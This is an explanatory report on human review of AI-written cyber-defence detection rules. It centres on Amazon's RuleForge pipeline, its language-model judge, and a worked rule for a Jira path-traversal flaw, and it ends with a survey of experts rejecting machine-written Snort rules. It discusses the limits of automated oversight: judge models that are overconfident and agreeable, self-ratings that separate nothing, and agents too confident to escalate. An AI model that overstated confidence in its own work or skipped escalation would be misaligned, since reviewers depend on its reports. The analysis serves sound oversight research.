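# Human approval gates in automated cyber defence: what reviewers can and cannot catch

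## What is an approval gate in automated security work?

An approval gate is a point in an automated process where work stops until a named person accepts it. In computer security, that work is usually a rule that recognises an attack, a repair to faulty software, or a recommendation to disconnect a computer that an intruder may control. Security teams now give a growing share of this work to AI systems, and many still have a person, the reviewer, decide whether it takes effect.

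Security teams automate mainly because of the volume of software flaws. The National Vulnerability Database, the United States government's public catalogue of these flaws, published more than 48,000 new entries in 2025. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes a system inside Amazon that writes detection rules with language models. The paper reports that in 2025 there were more than 15 high-severity entries for every rule that one internal team could write by hand.

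### From a disclosed flaw to a detection rule

Each entry in the database has a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name. A typical example is CVE-2023-26256, a flaw in STAGIL Navigation, a plug-in that adds menus to the project-tracking program Jira. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-26256* (2023), the American non-profit that maintains the CVE list reserved the number on 21 February 2023 and published the description a week later. One address in the plug-in returns the file named in the request's fileName field. In versions before 2.0.52, an outsider can enter "../", which means "go up one folder", in that field to leave the plug-in's folder and read other files on the server without logging in. Security engineers call this a path traversal. The record rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

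Installing version 2.0.52 fixes the flaw. Some companies don't install it immediately, and until they do, their defenders want to know whether anyone is trying to exploit the flaw. They need a detection rule, which is a written condition that marks an event, such as a web request, as a likely attack. The rule that Garg and colleagues print for this flaw marks a request if it goes to the vulnerable address and its query string (the part after the question mark) contains "../../". Ordinary Jira users may visit the address, but they have little reason to move up the folder tree, so a request that meets both conditions is very probably hostile.

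A rule can produce a false positive, by marking a harmless event as an attack, or a false negative, by failing to mark an attack. Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026), in *How It's Made*, illustrate both with a pair of rules for phpinfo, a function that prints a web server's configuration, which is useful to an attacker if the page is public. Their poor rule marks any request with "/phpinfo." in the address. It marks failed attempts, which they count as false positives, and misses attackers who encode the address and pages with other names that call the function. Their better rule marks the server's reply when "phpinfo" appears at the start of the page title, so it responds only when the server has given the information away.

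The poor rule matches something that tends to accompany the attack rather than the attack itself. Rules like this seem to be common. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of the rules in use at a commercial security provider, found that most of the rules the provider had acquired from outside probably relied on such proxies.

Two measures summarise how a rule performs. Precision is the share of marked events that really are attacks, and recall is the share of attacks that the rule marks:

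precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives)

People who write rules by hand do better on precision than on recall. Teuwen and colleagues ran workshops in which 60 participants, mostly master's students in security, wrote 3,146 valid rules with an average precision of 0.84 and an average recall of 0.59. Three working experts reached a recall of 0.65. The tests were deliberately hard, since many used newer or more evasive traffic that the writers could not see. The scoring also gave perfect precision to any rule that marked nothing. Even with these caveats, the human baseline for judging machine-written rules is well short of perfect.

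Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common attacks are among everything examined, and rule writers cannot control it. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack, and a rule marks 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it marks 99 attacks and 9,999 harmless requests, so its precision is just under 1%. If the engineer cuts the error rate on harmless requests to 0.1%, precision still rises only to about 9%. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, credit Axelsson with formalising the problem. They also cite a recent measurement from one large organisation, where about 0.01% of daily alerts (events a tool had already picked out as suspicious) were linked to a true attack. The base rate of faulty rules among candidate rules (machine-written rules that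 nobody has yet approved for deployment) also determines how often a reviewer should expect to reject one.

The alerts go to a security operations centre, or SOC, the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Ndichu and colleagues describe how SOCs usually divide the work. Junior analysts sort incoming alerts, more senior analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and a third tier hunts for intruders that no alert has revealed. Every false positive takes some of the analysts' time.

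### Alerting and blocking

A rule can alert the SOC and let a request through, or it can block the request, usually in a web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a website. This matches the distinction in Brooklyn College's teaching notes, *False Positives and False Negatives*, between detection, finding out that something undesirable has happened, and prevention, stopping it from happening. A mistaken alert wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but a mistaken block stops a customer from logging in or paying, and does the same to anyone else who sends a similar request, until somebody notices. Even labelling a user can do harm, and Garg and colleagues put precision ahead of recall because false positives would mark ordinary users as bad actors.

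There is also pressure in the other direction. On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson privately reported a flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, that let an outsider run code on a server with a single request. According to the timeline in React (2025), React released a fix and publicly announced the flaw as CVE-2025-55182 on 3 December. The flaw, soon nicknamed React2Shell, had the maximum severity score of 10. The same day, Amazon's cloud division published a bulletin, AWS's *CVE-2025-55182* (2025), with a firewall rule for customers to copy. By default, the rule blocks any request that meets all four of its conditions. The bulletin also recommends testing the rule first, in case it causes disruption. This is commonly done in log-only mode, where a rule records its matches in live traffic but blocks nothing.

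Customers who took that advice lost time. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports scanning and attempted attacks within hours of the announcement. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large number of websites, deployed its own rules with blocking as the default and counted 582 million matches by 11 December. If one in 10,000 of those matches had been harmless, the rules would have blocked about 58,000 legitimate requests. Cloudflare also had to add rules for variants that bypassed the original protection, and it told customers that filtering was no substitute for installing the fix.

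Speed also affects the material that people and machines use to write rules. Infosecurity Magazine's *React2Shell Under Active Exploitation by China-Nexus Hackers* reports AWS's finding that many public demonstrations of the attack contained technical errors and that some did not work in realistic conditions. A rule that matches a broken demonstration may still miss the working attack.

### Where a gate can stand

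Rules and patches (changes that repair the faulty software itself) go through an approval gate before deployment. One approval covers every event the rule will ever check, or every machine that will run the patch, so a small mistake can have wide effects. But the reviewer usually has some time and can ask for test results before deciding.

Approving a response to a live incident is a different job. An AI system examines a group of alerts, flags an employee's laptop as probably under an intruder's control, and recommends isolating it (cutting it off from the network). An analyst accepts or refuses the recommendation. The action affects one machine and the team can undo it, but the analyst has to decide on incomplete evidence while the intruder may still be at work. The decision also depends heavily on what the machine does for the business. An office worker can manage without a laptop for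 an afternoon, but isolating the server that takes a shop's orders may do more damage than the intrusion would have.

A gate can also stand before a message leaves the organisation. AI tools search software for unknown flaws, often in code that other people maintain, and someone should confirm that a flaw is real before the maintainers receive a report. Approving a false report wastes their time. According to React's timeline, security researchers at Meta confirmed Davidson's finding the day after the report, and the React team then worked with hosting companies and open-source projects to test and distribute a fix. A false report would have wasted at least the first day of that work.

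Because of these differences, a study of one review task provides limited evidence about another. A reviewer who reads a rule carefully with a day to spare may do much worse with an isolation request that needs an answer in five minutes.

### How closely a person is involved

A strict approval gate requires a person's consent for each item, an arrangement practitioners often call "human in the loop". In a looser arrangement, called "human on the loop", the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can stop or reverse what it does. If the person does nothing because of distraction, overload or sleep, a gate keeps a rule awaiting approval out of production, whereas a system that is only monitored deploys it.

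In an even looser arrangement, people can set a policy in advance, let the system act within it, and audit the records later. The policy might let the system isolate any ordinary laptop but never a server. An audit can improve the policy, but it comes too late to help anyone whose laptop was isolated by mistake.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. In the laptop case, the model predicts that an intruder is present and recommends isolation under all three arrangements, but they differ in who decides and when. With approval of each item, the analyst decides. With monitoring, the system decides and the analyst may overrule it. With a policy, people have decided in advance for a whole class of cases.

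The arrangements coexist, sometimes for the same threat on the same day. AWS added protection against React2Shell to the default version of a rule set it manages for customers. A customer that follows the default version had in effect agreed in advance to accept whatever AWS put there, while a customer that copied the separate rule from the bulletin made a decision about that one rule. Both cases could be called "human oversight", so it helps to ask which decision the person makes in any given system.

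### From author to reviewer

Security engineers reviewed each other's detection rules before AI systems began writing them. Amazon Science's *How Amazon uses agentic AI for vulnerability detection at global scale* describes the manual process used before RuleForge. An analyst found public code that exploited a vulnerability, studied how it worked, and wrote a detection rule along with queries to measure the rule's accuracy against traffic logs. The analyst ran the queries and tuned the rule until it performed well enough, then submitted it to another security engineer for code review.

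That last step comes from software development, and the wider movement to treat rules this way is called detection-as-code. Bulut, DePaolis and colleagues (2026), in *AVDA*, point to the software company Palantir, whose framework requires peer review and keeps every version of a rule. They also cite industry surveys in which 63% of security teams wanted to adopt such practices and 35% had done so. *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (2026) says that whoever signs off a rule should clearly be its owner. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (2026) says that every change should be tested, reviewed, documented and reversible, and that AI agents can speed up rule maintenance but cannot own the rules.

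Review is meant to work alongside testing. Teuwen and colleagues report that earlier work recommends testing a rule on known attacks and known harmless cases, then on historical harmless traffic, and then rolling it out in stages, starting with a small share of systems and expanding only if nothing breaks. They also note that most rules are never updated after release, so the review before deployment may be the last time anybody examines a rule's logic.

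AI enters this process at the writing stage. Bulut and colleagues at Microsoft compared three ways of using a language model to write rules. In the simplest, the model receives a description of the threat and writes the rule in one attempt. In the sequential version, software follows fixed steps to retrieve similar existing rules and gives them to the model as examples. In the agentic version, the model chooses its own steps. It can search the organisation's rules, look up which fields its logs contain, and change course based on the results, for up to 150 rounds before it delivers a rule. Agentic runs scored 19% higher than single attempts on a combined measure of similarity to rules written by the company's own engineers. The sequential version achieved 87% of the agentic version's quality with a fortieth of the tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

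A pipeline is agentic when models carry work through several steps and the result of one step determines the next. In RuleForge, a candidate rule that fails a check goes back to the generating model with the reasons for the failure, and the model revises it without anyone needing to intervene. The approval gate has changed little. Rules from the Microsoft system go through the same automated checks and human review as rules written by an engineer.

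The engineer's job has changed more. Amazon Science describes analysts' attention shifting "from authoring to review" and credits the shift with multiplying the team's output. But writing a rule also helped an analyst understand the attack. In Teuwen and colleagues' workshops, about half of the participants needed up to 35% of their time on a task before they had a valid rule to submit, apparently because they were studying the traffic and planning, and the other half took longer. When analysts wrote the rules, a peer reviewer could rely on a colleague who had done that studying and could explain why a condition was there. When a machine writes the rule, the team may have no one who has studied the exploit unless the reviewer takes the time to do it.

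## What does the engineer approve in Amazon's RuleForge?

In RuleForge, a security engineer approves one detection rule at a time. First, software chooses which flaw to cover, a language model drafts up to five rules for it, and automated checks discard the drafts that do badly. The engineer sees only the remaining drafts, so what an approval means depends on what the earlier steps filter out.

### From a list of flaws to five drafts

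RuleForge gives a priority score to each CVE that has no rule yet. Certain keywords in the description raise the score, such as those that suggest the flaw affects software used by large organisations, bypasses a login, or lets an outsider run commands. The score rises much further if there is evidence that attackers are already exploiting the flaw, which the system looks for in security news and the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Flaws that score above a set threshold go on to rule generation, and the system records why it chose them.

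Other keywords lower the score. The RuleForge paper gives isolated plug-in flaws as an example of a low-impact category, but the flaw in its worked example, CVE-2023-26256, is in a Jira plug-in. Such a flaw would presumably need something else in its favour, such as known attacks, to be prioritised. The engineer has no influence over the scoring, so if an important flaw is passed over, the engineer receives no rule to review.

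The generating model works from a Nuclei template. Nuclei is an open-source scanner that tests servers for vulnerabilities by sending them requests, and each template is a short text file that describes one flaw and how to test for it. RuleForge depends on the template's description of the flaw and its example of a malicious request. Only a small fraction of known flaws have a template.

A contributor who signs as pikpikcu wrote the template for the Jira flaw, *STAGIL Navigation for Jira Menu & Themes <2.0.52*. It contains a single request to the vulnerable address for `../../../../etc/passwd`, a file that lists the user accounts on a Linux server. The scanner then checks whether the request worked, mainly by looking in the server's reply for the line that describes the administrator's account. RuleForge's published rule uses only the request, so it can detect an attempt to read files but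 not whether the attempt worked.

The template also contains a mistake. Its description begins correctly but then includes the claim that an attacker can inject a script into a visitor's browser and steal login cookies. That is cross-site scripting, a different kind of flaw, and MITRE's record for this CVE mentions only reading files. The error does not appear in the published rule, but a model that relied on that sentence could have written a rule that looks for scripts, and any later check that used the same description might have approved it. An engineer can catch this sort of error in a minute or two by opening the official record, but may miss it if they read only the template and the rule.

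The generating model drafts five candidate rules from the template in parallel, each under a different configuration. Each draft can go through up to five rounds of refinement. The team reports that drafting several candidates consistently works better than drafting one, because the drafts take different approaches to detecting the same attack.

### Ten invented requests

RuleForge first tests each candidate on seven malicious and three harmless requests, which a language model makes up from the examples in the template. The candidate passes if it misclassifies no more than two of the ten. The team allows two errors because the model sometimes writes faulty tests, such as a harmless request labelled as malicious.

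This test is easy to pass. A rule that marks every request makes three errors and fails, but a rule that marks all seven attacks and two of the three harmless requests passes. So does a rule that misses two attacks but marks no harmless requests. Three harmless requests are also far too few to measure how often a rule will wrongly mark ordinary users' requests. A rule that wrongly marks one harmless request in a hundred would get all three right 97% of the time, though that error rate would be far too high in ordinary traffic. The test is useful for removing plainly broken rules, but an engineer can't conclude much more from a pass.

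A failed test also gives the generating model only the number of requests the rule got wrong, not which part of the rule caused the errors. The team built the next check largely to supply that missing information.

### A model that looks for faults

A judge model is a language model that scores the work of a generating model and gives reasons. RuleForge's judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, made by the AI company Anthropic. It receives the description of the flaw and the candidate rule, and it estimates two probabilities:

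- that the rule will miss some of the malicious requests described in the CVE
- that the rule matches something that tends to accompany the flaw rather than the flaw itself

The team chose these questions after discussing what human evaluators look for. The second is what went wrong with the poor phpinfo rule.

Software subtracts each probability from 1 to produce a score:

sensitivity score = 1 − probability that the rule misses attacks

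specificity score = 1 − probability that the rule matches a mere accompaniment

A candidate rule must score at least 0.5 for sensitivity and 0.7 for specificity. It can therefore go forward with up to a 50% chance, by the judge's estimate, of missing some attacks, but no more than a 30% chance of being misdirected. These thresholds fit Amazon's preference for precision over recall. If either score is too low, RuleForge adds the judge's reasons to the prompt for the next attempt.

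The wording of the questions affected how useful the answers were. When the team asked the generating model to rate its confidence in its own rules, it always answered between 0.7 and 0.9, so the ratings did not separate good rules from bad ones. A general question about confidence in a rule also worked badly. The judge did better when asked how likely a specific problem was than when asked how likely the rule was to be right, even though the two probabilities should add up to 1. The team thinks this is because language models tend to be overconfident and agreeable, and recommends telling the judge to act as a critic.

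### A test on real traffic

The last automated check runs the candidate rule on a random sample of production web traffic, up to five billion records a month, and counts the matches. If the matches come from between 10 and 500 internet addresses, RuleForge looks up each address's reputation in threat intelligence, which is information about known attackers and their methods. One source is MadPot, Amazon's network of decoy servers, which records the behaviour of anyone who attacks it. The rule passes if more than 70% of the addresses are labelled malicious.

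The paper doesn't explain what happens to a rule that matches fewer than 10 addresses or more than 500. A rule with thousands of matches is probably too broad, but one with no matches is harder to interpret, because even a good rule for a flaw disclosed yesterday will match nothing if no attacker has tried to exploit it yet.

Rules that inspect the body of a request skip this test. The body carries the contents of a submitted form or an uploaded file, whereas the Jira rule needs only the address and the query string. The team tests the rules that ignore bodies because the risk of false positives is highest there. That seems reasonable, since a condition on the body usually makes a rule narrower. But when a rule does inspect bodies, language models have written the rule, written the test requests and judged the result, so the engineer's review is the first check that does not come from a model.

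Where the traffic test is used, the judge removes weak candidates first, which saves money because looking up addresses is expensive. The team found that raising the judge's threshold substantially reduced the number of rules that failed the traffic test, while most of those that would have passed the test still got past the judge.

### What the judge's approval is worth

The team tested the judge on 100 generated rules. It counted a rule as correct if it passed the address-reputation test. It multiplied the judge's two scores to get one confidence score for each rule.

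The first measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen good rule higher than a randomly chosen bad one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. RuleForge's judge scored 0.75, so it would put about one pair in four in the wrong order. The sample was also small, at 100 rules. If half were good and half bad, sampling error alone would leave a plausible range of about 0.65 to 0.85. A judge in that range can usefully sort drafts, but it would make too many mistakes to approve rules without a person.

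The second measure was calibration, which is whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. Of the rules that the judge scores at 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be good. To measure this, researchers usually sort the rules into groups with similar scores and average the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all rules in the group) × |average score − share of good rules|

The judge's calibration error was 0.17, meaning its scores differed from the actual share of good rules by an average of 17 percentage points. With a typical gap, a rule with an overall score of 0.7 could have a real chance of being good nearer 0.53 or 0.87. The score is more useful for comparing two candidate rules than for estimating the chance that either is good.

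Both results depend on address reputation as the ground truth. Reputation describes the sender, and a hostile sender makes many kinds of requests, so a rule could pass because it matches something that many attackers' tools send, regardless of which flaw they target. The measurements show that the judge can partly predict the result of the next test in the pipeline. This is a good reason to run the judge before a resource-intensive test, but it is weaker evidence that the judge would agree with an engineer.

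The team tested RuleForge by having it generate rules for the same 50 CVEs twice, with up to five retries per rule. In the first run, RuleForge accepted or rejected each candidate rule using only the ten invented requests, and the only feedback to the generating model was how many of them the rule had passed. The second run added the judge's scores and reasons. Both runs produced the same number of good rules, but the second had 67% fewer false positives and 71% fewer rules that matched no address in the traffic.

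This is the best evidence that the judge helps, but the percentages are hard to interpret without the underlying counts. A fall from 3 to 1 and a fall from 15 to 5 are both 67%, and the first could easily be luck. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of rejecting candidates from the effect of giving feedback on how to improve them, and either might account for most of the gain.

If the effect is real, the engineer would see fewer faulty rules, and they would make up a smaller share of the rules to review. Suppose, for illustration, that the first run had produced 30 good rules and 15 faulty ones. With the judge, there would be 30 good rules and 5 faulty ones, so the share of faulty rules would fall from one in three to one in seven.

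Only one test compared the judge with human experts. The judge's reasoning matched the expert's on six of the nine rules tested. One expert complained that a rule for SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form, used too loose a pattern. The judge had flagged the same problem: the pattern would match any value containing a single quotation mark, so a customer's search for the surname O'Brien could have triggered the rule.

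In the other three cases, the judge was too confident and missed limitations that the experts had found. The team acknowledges that nine cases can show little. If agreement were a coin toss, the judge would still match the experts in six or more of the nine cases about a quarter of the time, so the result can't be distinguished from chance. The direction of the three errors is perhaps more informative than the six agreements, because in each one a reviewer who trusted the judge would have missed a fault.

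Another reason for caution is that Claude models both wrote and judged the rules. The team acknowledges that models may favour work from their own family, and suggests trying a judge from a different one. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and has replaced several times since. A current model might do considerably better, but a higher score on Amazon's measure would still only show that it was better at predicting address reputation. Amazon's newer security platform, the subject of SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches Continuum to find and fix code vulnerabilities at machine speed* (2026), uses more recent models, but it is a separate product.

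### Reading the rule for the Jira flaw

A rule that passes the automated checks enters Amazon's internal code review system as a review of its own. The engineer assesses four things:

- whether the rule is technically correct
- how likely it is to produce false positives
- whether it fits the available threat intelligence
- how well it detects the flaw it is meant to detect

The published rule for CVE-2023-26256 is short enough to check against this list. It is written in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and has three parts.

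| Part of the rule | Setting | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| First condition | `query_string` contains `../../` | The text after the question mark must include two consecutive steps up the folder tree |
| Second condition | `path` equals `/plugins/servlet/snjFooterNavigationConfig` | The request must go to exactly this address on the server |
| How the conditions combine | `and` | The rule marks the request only if both conditions hold |

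The logic is correct as far as it goes. If the model had written "or" in the last line, the rule would have marked every request to this address, and every request to any other address with `../../` in its query string.

False positives look unlikely, even though the rule would also flag a request with `../../` in a field other than fileName. The rule will flag attacks on servers that already have the patched plug-in, which is a problem only if the team wants alerts for successful attacks alone.

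To judge effectiveness and threat intelligence, the engineer has to know what attackers send. For this flaw there is a public record. *Exploit Attempts for "Stagil navigation for Jira Menus & Themes"* (Ullrich, 2023) describes requests that reached sensors run by SANS, a security training institute. The sensors recorded one attempt in March 2023 and then nothing until 17 July, when a burst of requests arrived from a single broadband IP address in China. The request was the same as the one in the Nuclei template, including an odd placeholder, `$textMime`, at the end, so the sender had probably copied public code. The rule would have marked it, since it has the right address and four steps up the folder tree.

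Ullrich also found attacks on a second address in the same plug-in, `snjCustomDesignConfig`. That address has a similar flaw, CVE-2023-26255, which became public at the same time. The rule doesn't mark these requests because the address is different. This isn't an error in a rule for CVE-2023-26256, but a reviewer who knows the history would ask whether CVE-2023-26255 has a rule too.

One request to the second address asked for `../dbconfig.xmlpasswd`, a file in which, according to Ullrich, Jira stores database passwords. This path goes up only one folder. If an attacker sent it to the address in the published rule, the rule would miss the attempt to steal passwords, because its first condition requires `../../` and the path contains only `../`. Shortening the text in that condition to `../` would fix this. The rule would become slightly broader, but the second condition would still confine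 it to one obscure address.

An engineer who knows something about how people attack Jira can find this weakness by reading the rule, but the judge might miss it. The judge's first question is about the malicious requests described in the CVE, and the only example in pikpikcu's template goes up four folders. If the judge kept strictly to that question, it would find that the rule catches every example it has. The model bases the ten invented requests on the same example, so they could easily have the same gap. A reviewer with outside knowledge adds most here, because the pipeline's automated checks largely share one source.

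A careful reader can't answer some questions from the rule's text alone. The second condition requires an exact match, so the rule may not protect a company that serves Jira from a subfolder such as `/jira` unless the system removes that prefix first. The rule may also miss an attacker who encodes the dots and slashes, depending on how the system processes a request before applying the rule.

The effect of an approval also depends on where the rule runs. According to Amazon Science, Amazon applies its detection rules to data such as requests to MadPot's decoy servers and probable attacks flagged by Sonaris, another internal system. Attacks are far more common in this data than in ordinary traffic. The rule in the earlier base-rate example had a precision of just under 1% when attacks were rare, but its precision would reach 99% if half of the requests were attacks. Approving a rule for decoy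 servers therefore does not show that it is safe to use in front of a shop's website.

If the engineer wants a change, the comments go back to the generating model, which revises the rule. In describing the review, the team does not mention whether the engineer also sees the judge's scores and reasons or the results of the traffic test. This matters because a list of the matched requests would let the engineer check the rule's behaviour instead of having to imagine it from the JSON alone.

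### Two accounts of the same pipeline

The paper and a less technical Amazon Science article describe RuleForge's checks in different orders. In the paper, candidate rules are tested on the ten invented requests before they go to the judge, while in the article the judge comes first. The order affects the cost and the feedback that the generating model receives, but a rule still has to pass both checks before it reaches an engineer.

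The paper and the article also differ on the traffic test, and this difference could matter more. The paper describes a test on production web traffic, with MadPot as one source of information about the addresses. The article mentions traffic logs "such as those from MadPot". Ordinary customers have no reason to contact a decoy server, so a test on MadPot's logs alone would reveal very little about false positives. The paper's account is more detailed, and the test it describes is more demanding.

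The Amazon Science article and the paper also present the 67% reduction differently. The article attributes it to using a dedicated judge instead of having the generating model assess its own work. But in the 50-CVE comparison, no model assessed the rules in the baseline, so the figure can't show the benefit of a separate judge over self-assessment. The paper's conclusion describes the reduction as achieved since the judge went into production in August 2025, but its only supporting evidence is the controlled comparison. The article also reports the agreement on six of nine rules without the warning about chance.

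Amazon Science calls the whole of RuleForge "agentic", describing it as a set of specialised agents that generate, evaluate and refine rules. This is fair in the broad sense of the word, but the steps run in an order fixed by software. In the paper, the agentic workflow is a separate experiment in which a model chooses its own next step, and it was not part of the production system.

RuleForge writes rules only for web requests, but Amazon's classification system also handles events from programs running on a computer, internet name lookups and cloud account activity. To address this limitation, the experiment gave an agent separate tools for writing web, program and cloud rules, a tool for passing a difficult case to an engineer, and a tool for giving up. All the tools were mocks that imitated RuleForge's typical successes and failures. The agent called the web tool once for a simple web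 flaw and returned the result. It stopped when it was given a document with no flaw in it. When the first tool failed on another flaw, the agent tried the alternatives and then passed the case to a person. These choices were sensible, but the experiment could not measure the quality of the rules because the tools were mocks.

The escalation tool would also change the engineer's job from approving every rule, as in the production system, to helping when the agent requests it. An agent that is wrongly confident won't request help. A company could add the tool, but it would still need the final approval.

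### What Amazon has not reported

Amazon has not published how often its engineers reject RuleForge's rules, how long they spend reviewing each one, or how the approved rules perform later. It reports RuleForge's output only in relative terms, because absolute counts could reveal which flaws Amazon can detect. Withholding the counts is sensible, but a rejection rate or a median review time would reveal much less.

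The closest figure to a rejection rate comes from another experiment outside the production system. The team tried to generate rules for ten flaws without Nuclei templates, using plain descriptions from eight entries in the National Vulnerability Database, one GitHub advisory and one security blog. The model could decline if it had too little information. It wrote eight rules, and human evaluators judged four suitable, including any that needed minor changes or that they accepted with low confidence. The most common reason for rejection was that no rule based on web requests could have detected the flaw effectively, so the model should not have written one.

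Reviewers rejected half of the eight rules, but that is too small a sample to draw many conclusions about production, where the templates provide better material and rules go through the full set of checks before review. The result does show that people reject a substantial share of this kind of work when the inputs are poor. It is unknown whether they still reject many rules after the judge and the traffic test have screened them. A rejection rate of 1% could mean that the automated checks leave almost nothing to find, or that engineers have stopped looking closely. To tell which, Amazon would need to track the approved rules and count their false positives and missed attacks.

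## Which faults do expert reviewers find in machine-written rules?

Amazon has not said why its engineers reject rules. The closest public record is a small survey from July 2026. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) showed machine-written rules to ten people with a background in intrusion detection and asked whether they would use them. Most of the answers were no, and the participants' reasons show what a person can notice by reading a rule.

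### Ten reviewers and four rules

The survey used rules for Snort, an open-source program that monitors network traffic and raises an alert when something matches a rule. The header of a Snort rule gives the protocol, the addresses and the ports (numbers that identify which program on a computer the traffic is for). The body gives the pattern to look for, any further conditions, and a message explaining the alert to the analyst. RuleForge's rule for the Jira flaw only had to describe a web request. A Snort rule can apply to many kinds of traffic, so there are more ways to get it wrong.

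The team approached 137 people found through its own contacts, earlier papers on automated rule writing and searches of academic profiles. Ten completed the survey. The paper calls them experts, but six had less than three years' experience, and eight were researchers, professors or doctoral students rather than working engineers. With so few replies, the sample may also over-represent people who already had strong views on AI-written rules.

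Each participant judged four rules, set in networks of 5 to 18 computers. Each computer had up to two known flaws (CVEs), so the largest network had about 36 to keep in mind. The screen showed the rule, a map of the network, the CVEs on each computer and any public code for exploiting them. Participants answered yes or no when asked if the rule was fit to adopt in that network, then rated their confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 5 (certain). Those who rejected a rule also estimated, on a five-point scale, how much work it would take to fix.

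In the first scenario, which had the smallest network, 70% of the reviewers found a fault in the rule, and average confidence was 4.0, the highest in the survey. In the last scenario, 60% judged the rule correct, but average confidence was only 3.3. Over the whole survey, 37.5% of the verdicts were positive. The paper presents this as a share of rules, but four rules can't produce 37.5%, whereas ten reviewers judging four rules each give 40 verdicts, and 15 of 40 is 37.5%. On that reading, the two middle rules received only 6 positive verdicts out of 20.

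In more than 70% of their answers, participants said they would not deploy the rule as written. They rated the repair work at 4.25 out of 5 on average. One participant said that an engineer would have to "research the vulnerability from the ground up" before starting to fix a rule. Writing the rule by hand would require the same research, so a bad candidate rule may save no time. Another participant thought one rule needed tuning rather than rewriting. Seven of the ten participants had little trust in a system that would deploy its own rules, and most said the reviewer would bear the main responsibility if an approved rule failed.

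### The faults they named

The participants' comments describe several kinds of fault, and a reviewer needs different knowledge to notice each one.

| Fault | Example from the survey | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Message contradicts the logic | The rule inspects SMB, a file-sharing protocol, but its message warns of password guessing against SSH, a remote login protocol | Only what the rule contains |
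| Missing tracking condition | The rule counts repeated events but does not specify whether to count them by sender or by target | How Snort counts |
| Wrong protocol | The rule looks for an old version of SMB in UDP traffic, but that version uses TCP, a different way of carrying data | How network protocols work |
| Wrong port | The rule watches port 22 for JumpServer, a gateway for administrators, which uses port 2222 | How the product is set up |
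| Wrong direction | The rule checks traffic travelling the opposite way from the attack | How the attack works |
| Pattern too general | The rule looks for a few bytes that ordinary file transfers may contain | What harmless traffic looks like |

A message that contradicts its rule should be the easiest fault to catch, because the reviewer can see both on the screen. If nobody notices it, the rule might correctly flag an attack on a file-sharing service while its message sends the analyst to look for password guessing somewhere else.

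A wrong port or protocol can make a rule useless without making it noisy. The participant who spotted the protocol error explained that SMB traffic over UDP is encrypted, so the rule would have nothing readable to match. In the SOC's records, such a rule looks the same as a good rule for an attack that nobody has tried yet. Checking a port can also require local knowledge, because a company can move a service to a different port. A reviewer who knows only the product's default could "correct" a rule that was right for that network.

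The most common complaint, made by four participants in similar words, was that a pattern was too general. One of them pointed out that the SMB rule did not check the protocol version, the message type, or where in the message the bytes appeared. The team's own counts support the complaint. The generated rules typically had only three to five fields in the body, fewer than rules in public collections, and most simply matched text or bytes.

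*Ruling the Unruly* found that rules matching a general characteristic, and rules with no limit on repeated alerts, significantly increased the workload of SOC analysts. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied more than 62 million alerts and found that 0.5% of the rules caused over 80% of the alerts and over 80% of the incidents that analysts investigated. A reviewer may therefore save more work by stopping one very noisy rule than by stopping a hundred silent ones. But a noisy rule is not necessarily a bad one, since analysts labelled only 16% of the investigated incidents as false positives.

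Some doubts were about the thresholds in the rules. One participant asked whether 100 alerts in 300 seconds, or one every three seconds, was enough to indicate an attempt to overwhelm a server. Another thought a rule looked correct but might flag a harmless computer that made a lot of requests. Both concerns are reasonable, but the participants needed to know how much traffic the server normally receives to resolve them.

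### Verdicts without an answer key

Nobody ran the four rules against attacks and ordinary traffic to find out which were faulty. So the survey shows which objections reviewers raise, but not how many objections were right or how many faults the reviewers missed.

The paper concludes that people can easily pinpoint problems in small networks, but the seven-to-three split on the rule for the smallest network doesn't support this. Either three of the ten people missed a fault or seven rejected a sound rule. In the last scenario the split was six to four, so at least four people were wrong. Some of the disagreement may have been about standards rather than facts, since one reviewer may tolerate more false alarms than another.

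Other disagreements were factual. One participant wrote that a rule used its counting condition correctly, while another, apparently discussing the same rule, did not think the tracking would work. At least one was almost certainly wrong, and a test with a few repeated requests would probably have settled it. Amazon's judge model agreed with human experts on six of nine rules, but that comparison has a similar weakness because it takes the expert's opinion as the standard.

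Di Filippo and colleagues also conclude that experience is critical. The four participants with at least three years' experience gave negative verdicts on 11 of 16 questions (69%), with an average confidence of 4. If the total was 25 negative verdicts out of 40, the other six gave 14 out of 24 (58%). With so few people, a gap of this size could easily be chance, and even a real gap would show only that the experienced group was harsher. Some of the experienced participants' comments, such as the explanation of how SMB travels over UDP, show detailed knowledge that the others may have lacked.

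The effect of network size is equally uncertain, because the rule changed along with the network. Participants were less confident when the network was larger, and this may be because checking a rule is harder with 36 flaws to consider instead of 10. But a clearly broken rule in the first scenario and a subtler one in the last could have produced the same results.

The rejection rate understates how often the model's raw output was unusable, because the team screened the rules before the survey. The team used Snort to check that the rules were valid and removed those with obvious inventions, such as an address that did not exist in the network. These inventions appeared in about 3% of generated rules when the model had only descriptions of the flaws, and in about 13% when it also had exploit code.

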